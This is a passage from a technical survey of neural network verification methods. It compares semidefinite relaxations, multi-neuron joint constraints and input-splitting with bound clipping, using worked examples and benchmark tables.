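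The entries of $P$ then no longer have to be true products, but positive semidefiniteness still requires the value $P$ gives for the square of any weighted sum of neurons to be at least the square of that sum.

For example, take two inputs between −1 and 1, with $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and output $f = 2.5 - y_1 - y_2$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (z + |z|)/2$,

$$y_1 + y_2 = x_1 + \tfrac12\bigl(|z_1| + |z_2|\bigr).$$

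The triangles limit $|z_1|$ and $|z_2|$ to 2 each, so the sum of outputs can reach 3 and the lower bound on $f$ is −0.5. The semidefinite relaxation uses $z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 4$. This limits $|z_1| + |z_2|$ to $2\sqrt2$ and the sum of outputs to about 2.41, which proves that $f$ is positive. PRIMA's joint constraints use the tighter limit $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, which gives the true minimum of 0.5.

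A semidefinite relaxation can also be no tighter than the triangle relaxation. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, both give a bound of −0.5. The semidefinite relaxation's matrix has an entry for $y_1 y_2$, but no constraint forces the two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ to be equal.

### What the matrix costs

A matrix for $n$ values has $n^2$ entries. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) gives the time for one step of a standard interior-point solver as proportional to $n^3m + n^2m^2 + m^3$, where $m$ is the number of equality constraints. If $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, doubling the width makes each step about 16 times as long. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth as roughly cubic, which would make the factor about eight. It puts the practical limit at about 10,000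 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem in two ways. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) introduced SDP-FO, a solver that never stores the matrix. Its time and memory per step grow only linearly with the number of neurons, but it may need very many steps. LayerSDP, a 2021 method by Batten and colleagues, uses a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires the matrices to agree where they overlap. For a network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, this replaces one matrix with 1,285 rows by one with 885 and four with 201. LayerSDP also adds the upper sides of the triangles, so its bound is never looser than the triangle relaxation's.

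### Constraints from eigenvectors

Lan and colleagues start from LayerSDP and look for the source of its remaining error. They show that the quadratic part of each ReLU condition has at most one negative eigenvalue, so it is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, minus at most one term $\mu t^2$. Here $t$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's output and the previous layer's outputs, with weights from the negative eigenvalue's eigenvector. For a neuron with a single input $x$, output $y$ and no bias, $t$ is about $0.92x + 0.38y$.

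Let $s$ be the matrix's value for $t^2$. Positive semidefiniteness ensures $s \ge t^2$. If $s = t^2$ for every neuron, the relaxation is exact. This is because the matrix's value for $y(y-z)$ is 0, and replacing the other squares by their true values can only lower it, so $y(y-z) \le 0$ at the solution. But $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$ make this product non-negative, so it is 0 and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

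The equation $s = t^2$ describes a parabola, which is not convex. If $t$ lies between $p$ and $q$, the straight line joining the ends of the parabola gives a valid linear constraint:

$$s \;\le\; (p + q)\,t - pq.$$

Lan and colleagues add one such constraint for each negative eigenvalue.

### Splitting the range of t

The line is furthest from the parabola at the midpoint, where the gap is $(q-p)^2/4$. Halving the range divides this gap by four, so for a range from −1 to 2, it falls from 2.25 to about 0.56.

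The search, called BaBSDP, takes the subproblem with the lowest bound and finds the neuron with the largest $\mu(s - t^2)$. It cuts that neuron's range of $t$ in half and solves a new semidefinite program for each half. This differs from both a neuron split and an input split because $t$ mixes values from two layers.

Lan and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is at least as good as LayerSDP's and never exceeds the true minimum. They add that the search can in principle continue until it reaches that minimum, because there are finitely many ranges and any range it keeps halving shrinks towards a point. The largest violation therefore tends to zero, and with it the relaxation's error.

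This is a weaker completeness guarantee than that of neuron splitting, because there is no fixed limit on how often BaBSDP may have to halve the same range. It proves a true property after finitely many splits only if the minimum is strictly positive. The published algorithm has no step for finding counterexamples, so it needs a separate attack to refute a false property.

### Results on fully connected networks

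The tests used the first 100 images of each dataset. The first six networks classify handwritten digits, and the last, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, classifies CIFAR-10 images. A name such as 6×100 means five hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each cell gives the percentage of images verified and the average time in seconds. The upper limit again comes from an attack.

| Network | Upper limit | Triangle program | LayerSDP | BaBSDP | beta-CROWN |
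|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94 | 7 / 2 | 91 / 2,036 | 92 / 2,161 | 88 / 8 |
| MLP-LP | 80 | 78 / 0.5 | 80 / 260 | 80 / 284 | 80 / 0.1 |
| MLP-SDP | 84 | 6 / 7 | 84 / 6,643 | 84 / 6,800 | 76 / 65 |
| 6×100 | 91 | 0 / 2.8 | 75 / 1,034 | 80 / 1,379 | 78 / 238 |
| 9×100 | 86 | 1 / 4.4 | 35 / 446 | 47 / 625 | 69 / 461 |
| 6×200 | 96 | 3 / 6.3 | 92 / 3,180 | 93 / 3,875 | 84 / 190 |
| CIFAR-10, 3×20 | 20 | 0 / 0.3 | 17 / 3,663 | 18 / 5,315 | 17 / 0.3 |

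Without splitting, LayerSDP verified most of the images on 6×100 and 6×200, where the triangle program verified almost none. It was also better than the original semidefinite relaxation with a single matrix, which verified 52 images on 6×100 and took 6,760 seconds per image. SDP-FO verified no images on the last four networks.

BaBSDP proved 20 more images than LayerSDP across the seven networks, 12 of them on 9×100. Lan and colleagues do not report the number of splits, but it was probably small, because every split requires two more semidefinite programs and BaBSDP took between 2% and 45% longer than LayerSDP. The experiments don't separate the effect of splitting from that of the eigenvector constraints.

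Beta-CROWN, which ran on a GPU, verified 492 of the 700 images, compared with 494 for BaBSDP. BaBSDP was ahead on five networks, usually by a few images and with much longer running times. On the CIFAR-10 network, it verified one more image but took about an hour and a half per image, compared with a third of a second for Beta-CROWN. Its clearest gains were on 6×200, where it verified nine more images but took 20 times as long, and on MLP-SDP, where it verified every image for which the attack had found no adversarial example. Beta-CROWN might have closed some of this gap if given as much time.

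These gains take a lot of computing time. On 6×100, LayerSDP averages nearly two minutes for each of the nine rival classes, while Beta-CROWN needed about 0.6 milliseconds per subproblem on the larger Base network. By De Palma and colleagues' estimate, a bound that takes about 200,000 times as long must save 17 or 18 levels of splitting to make up for the extra time.

### Width, depth and one split

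*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares how much splitting helps each relaxation. It derives a splitting rule for each, both for networks with one hidden layer. This Anderson is not the one whose convex-hull constraints Active Set uses.

For the triangle relaxation, they split on the sign of a neuron. Finding the neurons whose splitting reduces the error most is NP-hard, so they minimise an upper bound on the error instead. Their simplified rule picks the neuron with the largest product of triangle height and output weight. This product is the last term of the BaBSR score.

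One branching method for the semidefinite relaxation halves the range of a single input. If the relaxation's matrix variable $P$ had rank 1, its entry for each $x_i^2$ would equal the square of its entry for $x_i$. The total discrepancy between these values is provably at most $\tfrac14\sum_i (u_i - l_i)^2$, and splitting a range at its midpoint reduces this bound most. The method chooses which input to split using a second error bound, which depends on the largest absolute value any input can take. When all the ranges are equally wide, this selects the input furthest from zero, such as the brightest pixel, whether or not it affects the output. The guarantee is also weak, because the second bound decreases in only one of the two halves.

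The experiments varied the number of inputs and the number of layers separately, using random weights and a single split. They computed an upper bound on a quantity that must not exceed zero, so lower values are better. No bound reached zero, so the results measure tightness rather than the number of properties proved. Each cell gives the bound before splitting, the improvement from one split, and the time in seconds to compute the bound before splitting.

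| Network | Triangle relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 100 neurons | 126.9 / 7.1% / 0.7 | 16.8 / 11.9% / 1.7 |
| 20 inputs, 100 neurons | 386.5 / 5.7% / 0.7 | 54.0 / 0.02% / 1.9 |
| 80 inputs, 100 neurons | 1,591 / 6.0% / 1.8 | 310.4 / 0.02% / 9.8 |
| 100 inputs, 100 neurons | 2,185 / 0.4% / 0.8 | 383.6 / 0.03% / 5.0 |
| 5 inputs, 1 layer of 10 | 10.2 / 30.8% / 0.6 | 4.7 / 1.1% / 0.7 |
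| 5 inputs, 2 layers of 10 | 46.3 / 3.0% / 0.6 | 2.4 / 19.9% / 0.7 |
| 5 inputs, 3 layers of 10 | 627 / 0.0% / 0.6 | 36.3 / 5.3% / 0.7 |
| 5 inputs, 6 layers of 10 | 326,744 / 0.0% / 0.8 | 3,245 / 6.0% / 1.2 |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the triangle relaxation with splitting suits shallow, wide networks, and the semidefinite relaxation with splitting suits deep, narrow ones. The triangle relaxation's gain was 5–10% for seven of the 12 networks in this test and between 0 and 3.4% for the other five, although they describe it as a fairly constant 5–10% as the input grows.

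The semidefinite gain does shrink with more inputs, perhaps because splitting one of them then lowers the limit on the discrepancy by less. When all inputs have equal ranges, halving one range lowers that limit by 15% with five inputs but by less than 1% with 100.

The semidefinite relaxation remains a reasonable choice on wide networks, even though splitting improves it only slightly. On all 12 networks, it was tighter before any split than the triangle relaxation was after one, and it took at most 3.3 times as long. With 80 inputs, the triangle bound would need about 27 levels of splitting to match the semidefinite bound if every level gained 6%. The remaining reason to use the triangle relaxation is that some networks are too large for a semidefinite solver, but these tests did not include any.

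The depth test has a different weakness. The triangle relaxation used a neuron split chosen by an improvised extension of the one-layer rule, while the semidefinite relaxation used an input split. With only five inputs, halving the range of one may tighten the bounds on every later layer. A fairer test would have used input splits for both.

Lan and colleagues' results also show that greater depth can favour fast splitting. From 6×100 to 9×100, at the same perturbation, LayerSDP's count fell from 75 to 35, while beta-CROWN's fell only from 78 to 69. The semidefinite relaxation still beat the triangle program by a wide margin on the deeper network, as in Anderson and colleagues' test, but it lost to beta-CROWN, which could make many splits. This is consistent with the theory, since the exactness results that Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) proved in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying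 Robustness of Neural Networks* cover only a single neuron or a single hidden layer, under extra conditions.

### Has the cost barrier moved?

Little has changed for full semidefinite programs inside branch-and-bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) still describes semidefinite bounds as tighter but much more computationally demanding, and identifies hybrids with bound propagation as the recent development.

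SDP-CROWN, the hybrid by Chiu and colleagues, avoids the solver. It is designed for perturbations of bounded Euclidean length, so the possible inputs form a ball instead of a box. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box when it relaxes the neurons, and in $n$ dimensions the corners of that box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues derived a formula for the constant term of the linear bound by working out the dual of a small semidefinite program by hand. The formula has one extra parameter per layer, compared with $n^2$ for a full matrix.

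For $f = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on a disc of radius 1 around zero, both methods use a slope of $-\tfrac12$ in each input. The box gives a constant term of −1 and a lower bound of about −1.71. The new formula gives a constant term of about −0.71 and a lower bound of about −1.41, which is the true minimum.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images without splitting, taking 73 seconds per image. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS each verified 6% and took more than 280 seconds per image. Chiu and colleagues had trained all their networks to respond weakly to small changes, which makes them easier to verify. Even a crude bound that multiplies the layers' maximum stretching factors verified 47.5%, in about a second. SDP-CROWN's advantage also depends on the input region being a ball, because the usual box-shaped regions need no enclosing box.

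On the smallest network, a handwritten-digit classifier, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds, while GCP-CROWN used cuts and splits to verify 41% in 173 seconds. A full semidefinite program reached 53%, one point below the upper limit, but took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow to run on the other eight networks. Chiu and colleagues did not combine SDP-CROWN with splitting, although the SDP-CROWN bound can be used in any bound-propagation verifier.

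## Joint constraints for a chosen few neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, whereas a semidefinite relaxation relates all the neurons in a layer. Shmuel and Katz built their method, PMNR, into the verifier Marabou.

MN-BaB uses the multipliers of its joint constraints to choose splits, while PMNR uses a branching score to choose joint constraints. Splitting a high-scoring neuron would create two subproblems, but adding a joint constraint leaves only one problem to solve.

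### One round of PMNR

PMNR works in rounds. In each round, the verifier takes five steps:

1. It bounds every neuron with DeepPoly, a form of ordinary bound propagation, and stops if this already proves the property.
2. It chooses the slopes of the neurons' lower lines.
3. It scores the unstable neurons and picks two or three from one layer.
4. It computes joint constraints for them.
5. It solves linear programs with all the constraints to tighten the limits of neurons throughout the network.

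The verifier stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round changes nothing. It also stops if the limits contradict each other, which proves the property. Shmuel and Katz prove that the final limits are sound and never looser than DeepPoly's.

The score in step 3 adapts BBPS, a branching score that estimates the output's lower bound after each possible split. For each linear piece of a neuron, the new score bounds the output by linear expressions in one neuron of the same layer. It then combines the pieces and measures how wide a range the expressions allow. The verifier picks the layer with the highest total score, then the highest-scoring neurons in that layer.

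### Computing a joint constraint

The joint constraints, or bounding planes, have the form

$$\sum_k \epsilon_k\,(y_k - w_k z_k) \;\le\; t,$$

where $w_k$ is the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line. Each $\epsilon_k$ is −1, 0 or 1, and at least two of them are non-zero. Two neurons allow four sign patterns, three allow 20 and four would allow 72, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

The left side is fixed in advance, so the verifier only has to find $t$. Any value that the left side never exceeds is valid, and smaller values give tighter constraints. The verifier bounds the left side over the relaxed network with multipliers and gradient steps, much as beta-CROWN bounds the output, so every step gives a valid $t$. It uses the planes it has already optimised as extra constraints when optimising the next plane.

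The verifier then repeats the calculation for every combination of the chosen neurons' linear pieces. Two ReLUs have four combinations, and both neurons are exactly linear in each. Every input falls into one of the four, so the largest of the four values of $t$ is valid for all inputs. The verifier has in effect split both neurons, but only to compute one constraint, so the search still has one problem instead of four.

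Step 5 solves linear programs in a forward and a backward pass through the network. The forward pass uses the constraints on the current and earlier layers, and the backward pass uses those on the current and later layers. The linear programs also include the assumption that the output violates the property, so the resulting limits, like BICCOS's cuts, need to hold only for possible counterexamples.

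### A worked example

Shmuel and Katz illustrate the method on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, a layer of three absolute-value neurons, and two ReLUs. The output is $f = 26.1 - y_1 - 3y_2$. DeepPoly bounds $z_1$ within $[-1, 7]$ and $z_2$ within $[-5, 7]$. Its lower bound on $f$ is −0.15, just too low to prove that $f$ is positive.

PMNR computes eight planes for the two ReLUs. Seven of them add nothing, because they already follow from the separate bounds on the two neurons (one of the seven needs a minus sign that is missing from the printed list). The eighth is

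$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; \tfrac78 z_1 + \tfrac7{12} z_2 + 3.54.$$

Adding the upper sides of the two triangles gives the same inequality with a constant of 3.79. The joint constraint lowers this constant by 0.25, which raises the lower bound on $f$ by the same amount, to 0.1, and completes the proof. The true minimum of $f$ is 12.1, so the constraint closes only about 2% of the gap.

### Results on six small networks

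In the experiments, Marabou ran PMNR only at the root of the search tree, because running it at every subproblem would have taken too long. DeepPoly bounded all later subproblems. PMNR passes on only the tighter limits, not the planes, so the time per subproblem stays about the same and the only extra work is at the root. GCP-CROWN, by contrast, keeps its cuts throughout the tree.

The tests used 344 robustness queries on six fully connected handwritten-digit classifiers, with 280 to 800 hidden neurons each. The time limit was 14,100 seconds, almost four hours, on dual-core machines with 4 GB of memory and no GPU support. Most of the networks use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with 0 as ReLU does. Others include sign, maximum, sigmoid, multiplication or softmax functions, and none is a plain ReLU network.

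Shmuel and Katz compared PMNR with three other ways of tightening the bounds at the root, and also tested PMNR with randomly chosen neurons. F+BC solves forward and backward linear programs without joint constraints. PMNR-ALL computes joint constraints for nearly all neurons, in groups of neighbours. Each cell gives the number of queries solved and the average time per solved query in seconds.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | F+BC | PMNR | PMNR, random neurons | PMNR-ALL |
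|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU 5×100 | 100 | 97 / 129 | 97 / 137 | 100 / 67 | 100 / 68 | 40 / 5,003 |
| LeakyReLU 8×100 | 100 | 33 / 501 | 33 / 530 | 98 / 294 | 98 / 305 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU 14×28 | 36 | 26 / 16 | 27 / 54 | 29 / 1,321 | 29 / 1,147 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign, max | 36 | 18 / 6,742 | 9 / 2 | 18 / 6,138 | 9 / 34 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear, softmax | 36 | 10 / 46 | 10 / 38 | 29 / 54 | 10 / 69 | 36 / 6,485 |
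| LeakyReLU, sigmoid | 36 | 18 / 19 | 18 / 5 | 27 / 22 | 27 / 21 | 18 / 50 |
| Total | 344 | 202 / 751 | 194 / 168 | 301 / 619 | 273 / 261 | 94 / 4,622 |

PMNR solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, 65 of them on one network, LeakyReLU 8×100. The average times leave out unsolved queries, so they understate the improvement. If each unsolved query ran for the full time limit, the average over all 344 queries fell from about 6,300 seconds with DeepPoly to 2,300 with PMNR.

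PMNR was slower than DeepPoly on several dozen easy queries, which DeepPoly could solve without the extra work at the root. On LeakyReLU 14×28, PMNR solved three more queries than DeepPoly, but the average time rose from 16 to 1,321 seconds. Those three queries could account for the whole increase if each took close to the time limit. On the softmax network, a few neurons were not enough: PMNR solved only 29 of the 36 queries, while PMNR-ALL solved all of them but took about 120 times as long on average.

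PMNR-ALL is a poor proxy for other multi-neuron verifiers. On a 500-neuron network, it took about 30 times as long as PRIMA took on a ReLU network of the same size. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with PRIMA, k-ReLU and beta-CROWN to future work. They report no subproblem counts, so it is unclear how many splits the tighter bounds avoided.

### FaGMR: choosing groups by volume

PRIMA divides a layer into sets of a given size and takes groups of three neurons with limited overlap from each set. Müller and colleagues tuned the set size by hand for each network. Tang, Zheng and Liu (2023), in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, point out that many of these groups are redundant because other groups already imply their constraints. Their verifier, FaGMR, is designed to discard such groups before it computes any convex hulls.

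FaGMR assumes that a convex hull with a large volume is probably a loose relaxation. Computing the volume exactly would require the hull itself, so FaGMR brackets it instead. For a group of $k$ ReLUs whose inputs range over $[l_i, u_i]$ and lie together in PRIMA's octahedron-like shape $P$,

$$\frac{1}{(2k)!}\prod_{i=1}^{k}(u_i - l_i)\,u_i \;\le\; \text{volume} \;\le\; \mathrm{Vol}(P)\prod_{i=1}^{k} u_i.$$

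The upper estimate needs only the volume of $P$, which has half as many dimensions as the hull.

For each neuron, FaGMR goes through all the groups that contain it and keeps a list of candidates. It skips a new group if the group's lower estimate is at least as large as the smallest upper estimate on the list. If the new group's upper estimate is no larger than the largest lower estimate on the list, the new group replaces the whole list. Otherwise, FaGMR adds the group to the list. In an example with five neurons, this keeps six of the ten possible pairs.

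The replacement rule can discard too much. In the example, it replaces the pair of neurons 1 and 3, whose volume is between 1/6 and 1, with the pair 1 and 5, whose volume is between 1/24 and 1/2. These ranges overlap, so the discarded hull may be the smaller one. The result also depends on the order in which FaGMR considers the pairs. If it had considered the pair 1 and 5 first, it would have kept both.

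Selecting by volume also favours neurons with narrow input ranges, whose triangles are already fairly tight. In the example, the neuron with the narrowest range is in four of the six pairs, and the one with the widest range is in only one.

Tang and colleagues compared FaGMR with PRIMA's default settings and with a version of PRIMA that uses every possible group of three neurons. Each cell gives the average number of groups, the average time in seconds and the number of images verified.

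| Network and perturbation | Images | PRIMA, all groups | PRIMA, default | FaGMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, 0.015 | 979 | 11 / 43.9 / 974 | 10.4 / 38.8 / 974 | 8.7 / 33.5 / 974 |
| MNIST 5×100, 0.026 | 979 | 45.6 / 52.8 / 970 | 37.4 / 47.0 / 970 | 25.5 / 40.3 / 970 |
| MNIST 9×100, 0.026 | 947 | 1,500 / 96.8 / 891 | 338 / 61.6 / 911 | 139 / 57.6 / 911 |
| MNIST 6×200, 0.015 | 972 | 1,600 / 106.7 / 959 | 1,500 / 68.6 / 958 | 877 / 57.6 / 959 |
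| MNIST ConvMed, 0.026 | 983 | 324 / 99.7 / 973 | 208 / 60.1 / 975 | 108 / 54.8 / 975 |
| MNIST ConvBig, 0.03 | 929 | 366 / 114.7 / 922 | 259 / 89.6 / 924 | 126 / 96.9 / 926 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 4/255 | 471 | 3,000 / 49.0 / 452 | 2,300 / 34.6 / 452 | 1,400 / 24.2 / 452 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed, 2/255 | 312 | 15,400 / 649.5 / 288 | 2,400 / 251.6 / 295 | 1,800 / 223.6 / 295 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet2b, 1/255 | 161 | – | 7,000 / 407.5 / 158 | 1,100 / 199.4 / 158 |

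FaGMR always verified at least as many images as both versions of PRIMA. When PRIMA verified fewer, it was usually because it ran out of memory. On ResNet2b, FaGMR used 84% fewer groups and took half as long. It was slower than default PRIMA on MNIST ConvBig. Tang and colleagues report an average saving of 11.2%.

FaGMR reduces the running time by less than it reduces the number of groups, because PRIMA also has to solve the final linear programs. On MNIST 5×100 with the smaller perturbation, FaGMR cut the total time for generating constraints from 5,000 to 2,200 seconds, but the time for solving the linear programs fell only from 32,600 to 30,000 seconds.

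Tang and colleagues report verifying 911 images on the 9×100 network and 959 on the 6×200 network, which is puzzlingly high. Müller and colleagues tested what appear to be the same networks, with equal neuron counts, equal numbers of correctly classified images and the same perturbations. They verified 428 and 690 images, and their attacks showed that at most 820 and 901 could be robust. Either the set-ups differ in some way or some of the results are wrong. The comparison between the three grouping strategies is more reliable because they all ran in the same set-up, but the problems may have been unusually easy. On 5×100, there were at most 46 possible groups on average, fewer than the 56 that eight unstable neurons in one layer would give.

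### How much a few neurons contribute

When Shmuel and Katz limited PMNR to a single round, it added joint constraints for at most three neurons. Marabou still solved 298 queries, three fewer than with ten rounds, and averaged 451 seconds per solved query instead of 619. One group of at most three neurons therefore produced nearly all of PMNR's gain over DeepPoly.

On four of the six networks, choosing neurons at random solved exactly as many queries as choosing them by score. Choosing by score solved 28 more queries on the other two networks, where all the queries concern a single image.

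If almost any two or three neurons work about equally well, the joint constraints may not be the main cause of the gain. PMNR also optimises the slopes of the lower lines before it solves the linear programs, which could have helped regardless of the neurons chosen. F+BC has no joint constraints and solved only 194 queries, but Shmuel and Katz do not describe it as using the optimised slopes. Running PMNR with those slopes but without the joint constraints would separate the two effects.

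FaGMR reduces the number of groups but keeps at least one for every unstable neuron, provided the layer has enough unstable neurons to form a group. The experiments therefore show that PRIMA can drop many overlapping groups without losing proofs, but not that it could ignore most neurons. They did not include the same linear programs without joint constraints, so the total benefit of the groups is unknown.

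The evidence that the choice of neurons matters is better for verifiers that encode the chosen neurons exactly. Liao and colleagues solve the linear relaxation once and measure how far each neuron's relaxed output lies from its true ReLU value, weighted by its effect on the quantity being bounded. They prove that encoding a neuron exactly never improves the bound by more than this score, so the verifier can safely skip any neuron that scores 0. On one CIFAR-10 network, encoding four neurons chosen by this score gave the same accuracy as encoding 24 chosen by an older rule based on weights and input ranges, and random choice did worse than both. However, each bound uses its own set of neurons, with up to 48 in the early layers of the fully connected networks, so many neurons matter across the whole network.

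## Fewer subproblems without joint constraints: smaller regions and better splits

A verifier can also shrink the search tree while keeping the triangle relaxation. It can reduce the region of inputs that each subproblem covers, which tightens the intermediate bounds and so makes the triangles smaller, or it can choose better splits. Some experiments combine these methods with cuts.

### Input splits and the ACAS Xu networks

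Bound propagation already minimises over the input box, so it takes an input split into account without any multiplier. Every hidden neuron depends on the inputs, so a smaller box can tighten the bounds on all of them at once. If a first-layer neuron has weights $w_i$ and side $i$ of the box has half-width $\varepsilon_i$, the neuron's input covers an interval of width $2\sum_i |w_i|\varepsilon_i$. Halving side $k$ shortens this interval by $|w_k|\varepsilon_k$, which is 10% if the neuron has five inputs that contribute equally. The same cut shortens the intervals of the other neurons in the layer to varying degrees, and later layers benefit too. Some neurons become stable without being split themselves.

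With 784 equally important pixels, one cut shortens the interval by only 0.06%. Halving every side of the input box produces 32 subproblems for five inputs, but $2^{784}$ for a 784-pixel image. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* gives this exponential growth as the reason input splitting is intractable for image classifiers.

ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, is the standard example of a suitable problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes it as 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. A search over neuron signs may have to branch on up to 300 neurons, whereas a search over inputs has only five ranges to split.

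### Turning old bounds into new constraints

Bound propagation gives the output and each hidden neuron a linear expression in the inputs. Verifiers usually minimize the output's expression over the box and then discard the expression. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, keeps these expressions and uses them to exclude inputs that no longer need checking.

With input splits, the constraint comes from a lower bound on the output. If $f(x) \ge a^\top x + c$, the property holds wherever the right side is positive, so any counterexample must satisfy $a^\top x + c \le 0$. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and the verifier has found $f(x) \ge x - 0.4$. Only the inputs from 0 to 0.4 still need checking, so the verifier can split next at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

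A neuron split constrains the input through the linear bounds on the split neuron. If the split requires $z \le 0$ and the verifier has the lower bound $z \ge a^\top x + c$, then every input in the subproblem satisfies $a^\top x + c \le 0$. A split to $z \ge 0$ gives a similar constraint from the neuron's upper bound. Constraints accumulate along a path of splits.

Clip-and-Verify has two ways of using a constraint $a^\top x + c \le 0$. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box:

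1. For each input $i$, set every other input to the end of its range that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy.
2. Solve the constraint for $x_i$. This gives a new upper limit if $a_i$ is positive and a new lower limit if $a_i$ is negative.
3. Keep the new limit if it is tighter than the old one.
4. Minimise and maximise the stored expressions of the hidden neurons over the smaller box.

The last step avoids a new backward pass. Zhou and colleagues report a time of 0.3 seconds per subproblem for a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

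Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron's expression, without changing the box. To find a neuron's lower bound, it minimises that expression over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. Putting a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ on the constraint turns this into a maximisation over $\beta$ alone. The function to maximise is piecewise linear, so the verifier can sort the points where the slope changes and pick the best one. This gives the exact bound in $O(n \log n)$ time for $n$ inputs. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time, so the bound is still sound but may not be optimal.

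A general solver could do the same job, but far more slowly. On one ACAS Xu property, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per call, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had almost the same average error.

### A two-input example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate both methods on a network with $x_1$ between −1 and 2 and $x_2$ between −2 and 1:

$$z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

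The example's original goal is to prove that $f$ is never negative, which is false because $f$ is −1 at the corner $(2, 1)$. The example works if the goal is instead to prove that $f$ stays above −1.5. The bounds are $[-2, 22]$ for $z_1$ and $[-13, 5]$ for $z_2$, and the best lower bound on $f$ from bound propagation is about −3.17.

After a split on the first neuron, the half with $z_1 \le 0$ has $f = -\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, because the first ReLU outputs 0 there. Beta-CROWN's multiplier for the split raises the lower bound to about −2.78, which is still too low because the second neuron's triangle uses the limits from before the split, −13 and 5.

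Relaxed clipping uses the constraint $x_1 - 7x_2 + 6 \le 0$ to compute new bounds on each input. Because $x_2 \le 1$, the constraint gives $x_1 \le 1$, and because $x_1 \ge -1$, it gives $x_2 \ge 5/7$. The new box has 6% of the old area, and the upper bound of $z_2$ over it falls from 5 to about −2.71. The second neuron is therefore inactive, $f$ is exactly 0, and this half needs no further splits.

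Complete clipping maximises $z_2$ under the constraint itself. The upper limit with multiplier $\beta$ falls from 5 at $\beta = 0$ to −3 at $\beta = 5$, then rises, so the exact maximum is −3. Relaxed clipping gives a slightly looser limit because its box includes the corner $(1, 5/7)$, which violates the constraint.

In the other half, where $z_1 \ge 0$, the constraint does not move any side of the box, so the search has to split the second neuron. Relaxed clipping often fails to shrink the box in this way. For example, on the square where $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from −1 to 1, the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ excludes half of the area but leaves all four sides unchanged. The problem gets worse with more inputs, because step 1 assumes that all the other inputs take their most favourable values at once.

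### Clipping with input splits

Zhou and colleagues tested input splits on ACAS Xu and two other competition benchmarks, lsnc and nn4sys. The lsnc benchmark checks whether neural controllers keep a system stable, and nn4sys contains networks used in computer systems. With reordering, the verifier splits a box first and then clips each half, which removes more because the other inputs already have smaller ranges. Each cell gives the number of properties proved, the total time in seconds and the number of subproblems in millions.

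| Version | ACAS Xu | lsnc | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 138 / 281 / 7.2 | 40 / 115 / 142.3 | 194 / 1,581 / 4.4 |
| Relaxed clipping | 139 / 151 / 3.1 | 40 / 99 / 92.4 | 194 / 1,194 / 2.7 |
| Relaxed, with reordering | 139 / 150 / 2.6 | 40 / 98 / 66.4 | 194 / 1,166 / 2.3 |
| Complete clipping | 139 / 169 / 1.5 | 40 / 84 / 5.3 | 194 / 2,846 / 2.1 |

Complete clipping always produced the fewest subproblems, but it was the fastest version only on lsnc. There it removed 96% of the subproblems and reduced the running time by 27%, so each subproblem took almost 20 times as long. On nn4sys it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% more time than the search without clipping.

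The time saved on ACAS Xu comes almost entirely from two hard properties. Relaxed clipping reduced the search on one of them from 19 seconds and 5.5 million subproblems to less than 3 seconds and 0.3 million subproblems. The search without clipping failed to prove the other, and its total time of 281 seconds appears to include the 120-second limit for that property. On the remaining properties, relaxed clipping halved the number of subproblems, but the average time stayed at about one second.

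The gains were larger on problems that take days. For a quadrotor drone controller, the search without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. For a second quadrotor task with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

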